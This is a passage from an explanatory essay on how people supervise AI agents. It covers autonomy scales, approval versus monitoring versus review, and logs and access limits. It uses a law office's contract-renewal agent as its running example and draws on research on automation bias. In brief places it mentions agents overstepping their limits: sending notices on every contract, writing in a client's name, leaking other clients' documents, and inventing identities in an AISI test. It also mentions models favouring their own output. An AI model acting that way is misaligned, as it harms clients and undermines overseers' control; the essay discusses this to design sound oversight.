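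Like SAE, Eliot grades tasks separately, so one office can do some of its work at Level 0 and some at Level 2. But he prefers the levels to describe what technology can do in general. If the office checks contracts by hand even though suitable software exists, he would not call that task Level 0. His scale therefore measures what technology can do much more than what it is permitted to do.

### Galdon's levels and who takes the initiative

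For virtual assistants, Galdon and colleagues proposed seven levels: no autonomy, assistance, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, relational autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. The user has the initiative at the first three levels, the system has it at the last three, and level 4 is a neutral midpoint. They thought ten levels would overlap, while five would leave only one level between the midpoint and each extreme.

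They tested the scale on 50 people aged 18 to 67 from 14 countries, using eight hypothetical cases about health, identity, money and social life. On average across the cases, 68.75 per cent chose a level at which the user leads, 15.75 per cent chose the midpoint and 14.75 per cent chose a level at which the system leads. When the assistant could predict a person's sexual or political orientation, 60 per cent wanted it to have no autonomy in one case and 48 per cent in the other. More than a tenth would accept high or full autonomy only in the case about predicting domestic violence.

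These results are weak evidence that people want more control when a system handles sensitive information. The participants were imagining assistants they had never used, and Galdon and colleagues do not explain how they recruited them. Two of the figures also conflict, since 44 per cent used a box marked "other" and 66 per cent were content with the levels on offer, which makes 110 per cent.

The survey was also meant to show that the seven levels were enough, and nobody proposed an eighth. In a separate exercise, design students came up with 24 unintended consequences, all of which fitted the scale. But a scale that runs from no autonomy to full autonomy will cover almost anything. A more demanding test would have been to check whether different people give the same system the same level.

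### Five roles for the user

According to SAE International's *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), J3016 gave more attention to human roles as it developed. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their whole scale on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user may be a person or another AI agent.

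A single imagined agent illustrates the levels. It shares a computer with its user and can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release.

- Level 1, the user as operator: the user plans the research and makes the decisions. The agent may suggest search terms or summarise a report, but it acts only when the user asks or agrees.
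- Level 2, the user as collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis and delegate the reading, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Level 3, the user as consultant: the agent leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over or edit its work directly.
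- Level 4, the user as approver: the agent contacts the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs something like a password, or reaches an action that requires approval. The user can specify such actions in advance.
- Level 5, the user as observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

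The difference between Levels 3 and 4 can be small in practice. Before writing the final report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a Level 4 agent would choose a bulleted document and only ask the user to confirm.

Feng and colleagues keep the agent's model, tools and surroundings the same throughout to support their main claim, that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a simple program that can only use a calculator can have a high level if it runs all day without supervision. Autonomy in their sense is close to permission, though the designer builds much of it into the product. They recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and Level 4 for jobs with many minor decisions. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most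 cases, with possible exceptions such as a sealed test environment.

The claim is convincing as long as "separate" doesn't mean "unrelated". An office can let an unreliable agent send letters on its own, but it can't make the letters correct just by deciding to.

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A developer would submit the agent to an independent body, with evidence that it behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. In the fuller version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they suggest that government agencies such as AISI,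 non-profit organisations or companies could issue the certificates.

To find an agent's level, the tester would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it reached a chosen success rate on them all, it would be at Level 5. If not, the tester would add approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reached that rate. In 2025, Cihon and colleagues suggested inspecting the agent's code instead, which takes fewer resources. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how an agent and its user interact.

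Their own test has a more basic problem, because the least help an agent needs to succeed depends largely on its capability. An agent that sends letters without asking anyone, and gets many of them wrong, would fail the first round. It might succeed only with a collaborator's help, so it would get Level 2. Its certificate would suggest that it works closely with people, when in fact it does badly without them. A certifier would also need to test what the agent does when nobody answers its questions.

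### The contract agent on three scales

The scales can give the office's agent widely different grades. Suppose it initially handles renewals as well as a lawyer who knows the subject, and that renewals count as an area of law for Eliot's purposes. In the first row of the table, a lawyer approves each letter and the agent does the rest. In the other rows, the agent sends letters by itself and reports each one to the lawyer, who can read the log or switch the agent off. In the last row, it also miscalculates the notice period in 80 of the 1,000 contracts.

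| Arrangement | Ten-level list | Eliot, 0 to 6 | Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent agent, lawyer approves each letter | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Competent agent, sends letters and reports them | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent with eighty errors, sends letters and reports them | 7 | 3 | 5 |

When the lawyer stops approving letters, the agent's level rises on two scales but not on Eliot's. When the agent starts making errors, its level changes only on Eliot's scale, because his test of autonomy includes competence.

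Even the two scales that track permission rank approval differently. The ten-level list puts it halfway up, while Feng and colleagues put it one step from the top. The list grades the decision to send a letter, whereas their scale covers the whole job, including choices the lawyer never sees.

An office learns very little from a vendor's claim that an agent is "Level 4", because the level means something different on each scale. On the ten-level list, a level 4 system suggests one option and leaves the rest to the person. On SAE's scale, a level 4 system drives without supervision under defined conditions. On Eliot's, it reasons alone within one area of law, and on the scale by Feng and colleagues, it needs its user mainly for approvals.

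### Stakes, reversibility and subtasks

None of these numbers measures how serious a mistake would be. An agent that acts and then informs the lawyer is at level 7 on the ten-level list whether it puts a reminder in a calendar or tells a landlord that a client will not renew its lease. The lawyer can delete a mistaken reminder, but the landlord may have found another tenant by the time the lawyer reads the agent's report.

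Stakes and reversibility don't always go together. A missed deadline on a coffee machine rental may be impossible to undo, but the client will lose little. A wrong calendar date for a major supply contract is easy to correct but very expensive if nobody does. Feng and colleagues let users choose which actions need approval, but they acknowledge that an agent may have difficulty identifying which actions are consequential. They also point out that requiring a single simple approval may hardly reduce the risk. An agent that can make money once its user clicks "yes" is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

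The office can deal with some of this by giving each kind of action its own level. It might let the agent set reminders and report them afterwards (level 7 on the ten-level list), send letters to clients once a lawyer approves them (level 5), and suggest drafts of formal notices to the other side for a lawyer to send (level 4). The average of these levels, a little over 5, would suggest that a lawyer approves everything the agent does, although the agent sets reminders without approval.

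## How supervision changes when the system chooses its own steps

Giving each kind of action its own level determines when a lawyer steps in. What the lawyer can achieve depends on whether they check the agent's work before a step takes effect, while the work is going on, or after it is finished. The timing affects what they see, what they can still stop and what they can undo.

### Approval, monitoring and review

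Suppose one of the 1,000 contracts is a warehouse lease. The client wants to leave, and the landlord must receive notice by 30 June. The agent has read the lease, found an amendment and written the notice.

Under approval before action, the agent stops there. A lawyer opens the draft, compares the date and the landlord's address with the lease, and approves or rejects it. The landlord receives nothing until the lawyer approves, so a mistake in the letter wastes only the time it takes to correct. But the lawyer sees only what the agent shows them. If the agent relied on an unsigned amendment, the draft may look perfect unless it cites the amendment and the lawyer opens that document. Waiting for approval can also cause the loss the office wants to prevent, because a correct letter may sit in the drafts folder until 1 July.

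Under monitoring during action, the agent sends the notice and moves on to the next contract while the lawyer watches a running list of what it does. The lawyer now sees the searches and the emails to clients as well as the letters, and can pause the agent or take over. But the lawyer can stop only what has not happened yet, and the warehouse notice may appear on the screen less than a second before it goes out. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the agent can act faster than the lawyer can read. If the agent sends two hundred letters an hour and the lawyer needs three minutes for each, the lawyer can read only twenty, or a tenth of them.

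Under review after action, the agent finishes the batch and the lawyer checks all or a sample of the results. The lawyer then has the fullest view, including the replies, and can compare contracts. They might notice that the agent miscalculated the notice period in every lease from the same landlord. By then it is too late to stop anything in that batch, and a correcting letter works only if the landlord accepts it or it is legally valid.

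Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, set out the more common vocabulary for these arrangements. A human "in the loop" influences most or all of a system's decisions for as long as it operates. A human "on the loop" supervises, but the system can usually carry on without them. A human "out of the loop" rarely or never monitors the system or intervenes while it runs. A lawyer who approves every step is in the loop, and one who monitors the system is on it. Review afterwards fits these terms badly, because a lawyer who reads all the letters the next morning was out of the loop while the agent ran, yet may know far more about its work than a colleague who glanced at the screen all day.

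### Checking the result and checking the means

The date-extraction program has a simple specification, which is to list the end date of each contract's current term. The paralegal can check the list against the contracts. How the program searched hardly matters, because it can only read files and write a list. Its steps are also fixed, so they need checking only once.

At the end of the year, the office could also check the agent's result against its goal by counting the clients who missed a deadline. That count would not show what the agent did to meet the deadlines. It could meet them all by giving notice on all 1,000 contracts, including those with suppliers that the clients wanted to keep. It could obtain a missing amendment by writing to the other side in the client's name, or attach another client's contract to explain what it was looking for. Similarly, in the UK AI Security Institute's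 test in July 2026, checking only whether the agent had solved the security challenge would not have revealed the identities it invented along the way.

A longer specification helps. The office can add that the agent must never give notice without the client's instruction and never show one client's documents to another, and somebody can then check the record of its actions against those rules. But nobody can list every unacceptable way of reaching a goal, so the supervisor also has to check which documents the agent relied on, whom it contacted and what it told them.

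An agent's decision to do nothing is the hardest to check because it produces no letter. The office can make these decisions visible by asking the agent for one line per contract, with a reason wherever it took no action. If the agent receives 1,000 contracts and returns 994 lines, a person should check the six missing contracts straight away.

### Access limits, logs and compulsory approval

Checking how an agent did a task takes longer than checking dates, so it helps to limit the methods available to it. If the agent's account can open the contracts folder but not the litigation files, nobody has to check whether it disclosed anything from the litigation files. Restricting its email account to addresses already in the client database prevents it from writing to strangers. A cap of fifty letters a day limits how far a mistake can spread before someone notices it.

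These limits work even when nobody is watching, a considerable advantage over the three arrangements. They also make the agent less useful. An agent that can write only to known addresses cannot request an amendment from a former landlord's solicitor whose address is not on the list. Broad tools are hard to limit at all, because the same mailbox can send a polite reminder or a binding notice.

Monitoring and review depend on an action log, although the log itself prevents nothing. A useful entry records the time, the action, the file version the agent opened, the recipient, and the name of anyone who approved the step. The mail server and the document system should write these entries, and the agent should not be able to edit them. An agent's own summary of its work may be wrong, like its other output, and is most likely to mislead about a step the agent misinterpreted.

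The office can require approval for steps that cannot be undone. It should list these steps itself, by type of action: formal notices, payments, deletions, and anything sent to a court. An instruction to "ask before doing anything irreversible" would leave the agent to decide what counts, which the rule was supposed to prevent. For practical purposes, a step is irreversible if the office could not restore the earlier position by itself without unreasonable expense or effort. The warehouse notice was irreversible in this sense. A clumsy email asking for a signed copy is not, because a second email can easily repair it, even though the first cannot be unsent.

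Software can do some of the checking. Gipiškis and colleagues list two kinds of supervisor besides people: reliable AI systems that are weaker and less autonomous than the one they monitor, and programs that apply fixed rules. In the law office, a short program could hold back any notice dated after the deadline in the contracts database, or addressed to anyone other than the person named in the notice clause. Because that program is automation, the office can test it on fifty known contracts and rely on what it finds, although it catches only the errors its programmer thought of.

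### What review of 1,000 contracts catches

However the office arranges its checks, it has to decide how many contracts a person will read. Some simple arithmetic shows what it gets for the time. If N is the number of contracts, p the share that contain an error, r the share that someone reviews and d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, then on average

errors left = N × p × (1 − r × d).

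The first part, N × p, is the number of errors before review. Review covers a share r of them and catches a share d of those, so it removes a fraction r × d of the errors.

If 2 per cent of 1,000 contracts contain an error, there are 20 errors to find. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors in what they read would miss 20 × (1 − 0.8), or 4, by reading every contract. Reading a random tenth would leave an average of 20 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8), or 18.4. At three minutes a contract, the full review takes 50 hours and the sample takes 5.

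The sample is no more efficient than full review, since both catch about one error for every three hours of reading. Moving from the sample to full review takes 45 more hours and catches 14.4 more errors, so it is worthwhile if the average error would cost more than about three hours of a reviewer's time. An extra year of a major supply contract certainly would, but an extra year of a coffee machine contract might not.

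An office can improve on this rate only by choosing which contracts to read. Suppose 200 of the contracts have amendments and contain 16 of the 20 errors. A reviewer who reads only those 200 catches 12.8 errors in 10 hours.

| What a person reads | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A random 100 contracts | 5 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| The 200 contracts with amendments | 10 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
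| Those 200 and a random 80 of the rest | 14 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| All 1,000 contracts | 50 | 16 | 4 |

Targeting fails if the office is wrong about where the errors are. If the 200 contracts with amendments contained only 2 of the 20 errors, reading them would leave 18.4 errors, the same number as the random sample, and take twice as many hours. Reading the random 80 in the fourth row catches very few errors, but it is how the office would find out that it was targeting the wrong contracts.

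The formula assumes that the sample is random, and that the reviewer is as accurate on the last contract as on the first and corrects errors without adding new ones. The second assumption is doubtful over 50 hours of reading, since people tend to miss more when errors are rare and the work is dull. Another usual assumption is that errors are independent. If they aren't, the average still holds, but a single result can fall much further from it.

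Errors that share a cause can be easier for a reviewer to find. Suppose 15 of the date-extraction program's 20 errors occur because the end date is in a separate schedule. A reviewer who checks a random tenth of the contracts will catch at least one of the 15 about seven times in ten, and can then ask why it happened and search for every contract with such a schedule. With five hours of sampling, the reviewer may find most of the errors this way. An agent can also repeat a mistake, for instance if it misreads its instructions at the start, but its errors are more likely to come from circumstances peculiar to one client, so catching one reveals little about the rest.

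A clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks. With 20 errors among the 1,000 contracts, a reviewer who reads a random 100 will find none nearly one time in five. The formula measures errors caught, not harm avoided. A full review that catches 16 of the 20 bad letters stops those 16 from going out if approval is required before action. If the review happens after action, all 20 have already gone out, and catching 16 gives the office a chance to correct them.

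### Fifty steps in a row

In the 2 per cent figure, each contract counts as a single attempt. But an agent may take dozens of steps on one contract, and later steps build on earlier ones. If it picks the wrong amendment, it will calculate the wrong deadline and put the wrong date in a well-written letter. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, so nearly 400 of the 1,000 contracts would contain a fault. To bring the error rate back to 2 per cent, each step would have to succeed about 99.96 per cent of the time.

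This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that one failed step ruins the result, and that nothing repairs it. In practice, results can be better. An agent whose email bounces can look for another address, and if failures cluster in a few difficult contracts, more of the easy ones are completed correctly. The 60 per cent figure therefore illustrates the risk of long chains of steps but doesn't predict how any particular agent will perform.

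It does show why the timing of a check matters. If something catches and repairs four-fifths of the failures as they happen, each step in effect succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time, and the whole chain about 90 per cent. A lawyer can't check fifty steps for every contract, but the office could have a program test the mechanical steps and ask a lawyer to confirm the step that most of the others depend on. For a lease, that is probably the choice of governing amendment.

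### How people supervise agents in practice

The best public records of how people supervise agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but could see only single actions in the data from the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

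Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening.

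That is plausible, but not every interruption is evidence of vigilance. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the person had enough to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

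The agent did some of the supervising itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to let the user choose between approaches, while only 11 per cent of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Anthropic's researchers concede that it may not stop at the right moments. For example, an agent will not ask about an amendment it has misread with complete confidence.

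In other companies' software, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, where a mistake is presumably harder to spot. Of nearly a million sampled actions, about 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, but Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the office's agent would do routinely.

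Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action, which creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that answer, and its data don't show whether users who stopped approving each step ended up with better or worse work. The closest evidence comes from its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while success on their hardest tasks doubled, although Claude itself judged that success. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal notice may take as much expertise as writing one, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge. The advice makes sense for searching a folder but is much less convincing for the warehouse notice.

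Later records show people delegating still more. Another Anthropic study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, puts average use at 20 hours a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes researchers who run several agents at once, while people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to deploy. OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this ratio measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but watch agents could give each hour of their work only about nineteen minutes of attention.

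How much attention an agent needs depends heavily on the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures showing that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Reviewing all of this work at the same rate would waste time on the training-run checks and miss many errors in the complex coding.

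Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, likewise finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. The 88 per cent includes both changes that a person redesigned and changes for which a person gave the agent one hint, and it does not show whether anyone reviewed the other 12 per cent afterwards.

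Whether people still need to be involved depends partly on the quality of the system's work, which the research group Epoch AI tested on its own tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the group's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards the group applies to people. The leading models scored 65 per cent on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did meet the standard for a contractor at analysing a data centre.

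These are one organisation's tasks, and a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that 35 per cent of the output was wrong, so the review formula shouldn't use the score to set an error rate. How the models fell short is more useful to a supervisor. In research tasks they tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings, and a reader who checks only individual facts could easily miss both faults. They also preferred their own output to better human work. An office that wants one AI system to review another's letters should first check whether the reviewer has the same preference.

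None of these records shows the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which matters most in the arithmetic. A log shows that somebody clicked "approve", but not whether they opened the lease. Records can also be wrong about the share of actions reviewed. Anthropic had Claude classify each action, and Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the figures for involvement are upper bounds. On the other hand, Anthropic's researchers could not see checks that a customer carried out later, or tell real actions from tests. An office can measure its own catch rate more directly by putting, for example, twenty wrong dates into a batch before review, counting how many the reviewer finds, and removing the rest before anything goes out.

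### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so a system that chooses more of its own steps needs stronger oversight.

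The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor its operation and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who sees a ranking of applicants but may not depart from it would therefore not meet these requirements.

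Article 14 generally leaves open whether people supervise through approval, monitoring or review. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. Its other oversight measures suit a system that produces an output for a person to use, such as a score or a ranking, better than they suit an agent. A stop button cannot recall a letter that an agent has already sent, and the power to reverse an output helps only if someone can undo what was done. The duty to monitor the system's operation best covers an agent's choice of how to carry out a task.

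The law office's renewals agent would probably fall outside Article 14, because the high-risk category covers AI that helps courts to research and interpret facts and law, but not a private firm's contract administration. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and in 2026 both the European Parliament and the Council supported fixed later dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Those are the dates to plan around, but an organisation whose system is close to the high-risk boundary should confirm them in the current consolidated text of the Act.

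## Why people miss the errors they are asked to catch

Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness gives limited protection. In a 2025 trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output still diagnosed less accurately when ChatGPT's advice contained mistakes. Researchers have studied such lapses for decades, starting with people who supervised aircraft and industrial plants.

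### Bainbridge in the control room

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants in which a computer ran the process while an operator watched for faults and took over when needed. Companies had installed the computers because they did the job better than the operators, and then asked the operators to check the computers' work.

Experiments published in 1950 showed that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A paralegal could likewise tick off 1,000 renewal dates without noticing what they are.

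Operators who only monitored a process also knew less about its state. Someone who runs a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of it that includes predictions and decisions as well as readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Researchers now call this kind of picture situation awareness, which *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) briefly defines as "knowing what is going on". A lawyer who opens the agent's finished notice without having worked through the warehouse lease can't remember that the client never returned the signed amendment.

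Skills also fade without use. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge argued that operators learn to run a plant only by running it and getting feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. The most successful systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so they might need the most spending on training.

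Language models can write persuasively, unlike the computers Bainbridge described, and their fluency may also lead people to miss errors. This explanation has the weakest evidence of those given here. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people trust an answer more than it deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites related work in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling that they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

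In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their account of complacency as a tendency to rely on the system, and of automation bias as a tendency to adopt its advice without checking it independently. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people divide their limited attention. On this view, a reviewer can miss an error without being lazy or gullible. After seeing two hundred correct dates, the reviewer may reasonably give more attention to other work and then miss a date that is wrong.

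Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the system did not flag. The lawyer risks an error of omission when the agent wrongly decides that a client needs no letter.

### More automation and worse recoveries

In 2014, Onnasch, Manzey and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within one stage of a task, or if it took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They then calculated how closely people's results followed the degree of automation, on a scale from +1 (results always rose as automation increased) to −1 (results always fell as it increased).

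| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

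The second row concerns complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task themselves. A lawyer more often faces a system that seems to be working but has given a wrong answer. The last row is closer to the lawyer's situation, because Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness. But its results are less consistent, since four experiments found no effect on awareness and two found an improvement.

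The effect was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing the action themselves helps people maintain the understanding of the situation they need to take over. For the law office, this would favour an agent that assembles the lease and its amendments and leaves the lawyer to decide whether to give notice.

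That advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers found the pattern after the main analysis, and not all six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students, and the correlations use only rankings, so they show the direction of an effect but not how many more errors to expect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but they still have doubts about prediction because they regard complex workplaces as essentially unpredictable.

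### Experts given wrong advice

Experiments on professionals give clearer estimates of how much a wrong answer can mislead an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

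Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of those cases wrong. The researchers made up the AI tool and its errors, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how often a real tool misleads them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial of physicians who had taken a course in AI. The researchers randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two equal groups and gave everyone six written cases and 75 minutes. One group could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. About 70 per cent of each group chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

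Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss on them was about 28 points.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without it. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI support greatly improved the participants' decisions, while incorrect support reduced their accuracy to well below that baseline. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect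 computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had spotted without help.

Some of this may not be specific to AI. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label. A wrong note from a senior colleague might therefore mislead a lawyer as badly as a wrong note from the agent, and it would be unfair to compare reviewers who receive AI advice with reviewers whom nobody influences.

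People also catch many errors. In one study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected or corrected the rest. But a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. If staff in an office can approve an AI agent's letter with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, the office should expect too many approvals.

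The evidence for law is much thinner. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. However, students who check more may be more likely to find fabrications, and nobody observed whether they checked. A public database of AI hallucination cases, cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), listed 1,434 worldwide by 14 May 2026. These cases show that checking fails, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of documents that lawyers checked successfully.

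### Whether unused skill fades

Colonoscopy is a good test of Bainbridge's worry about skill because doctors can do the same examination with or without AI that marks suspected growths. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. As Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI (795) with those from the three months after (648). Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

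Zhou gives good reasons for caution about the drop of six points in three months, which would otherwise be alarming. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, but others may remain. They did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what the doctors found. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

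*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after it was taken away. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it, which was not significantly different from the original rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

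This study also had few doctors and no random assignment, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Its margins of error include a small loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish loss, if the two measures are comparable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, even found that those who trained with AI performed better later.

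Studies disagree about how AI affects learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a trial of 211 students by Contractor and Reyes, access to AI raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

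In both trials, people who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who had it produce the work. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect keener learners choosing explanations. The pattern is still plausible, and asking for explanations seems an easy precaution. A trainee who asks the agent why one amendment overrides another is practising a judgement they will later need as a reviewer.

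### Checking an agent's work

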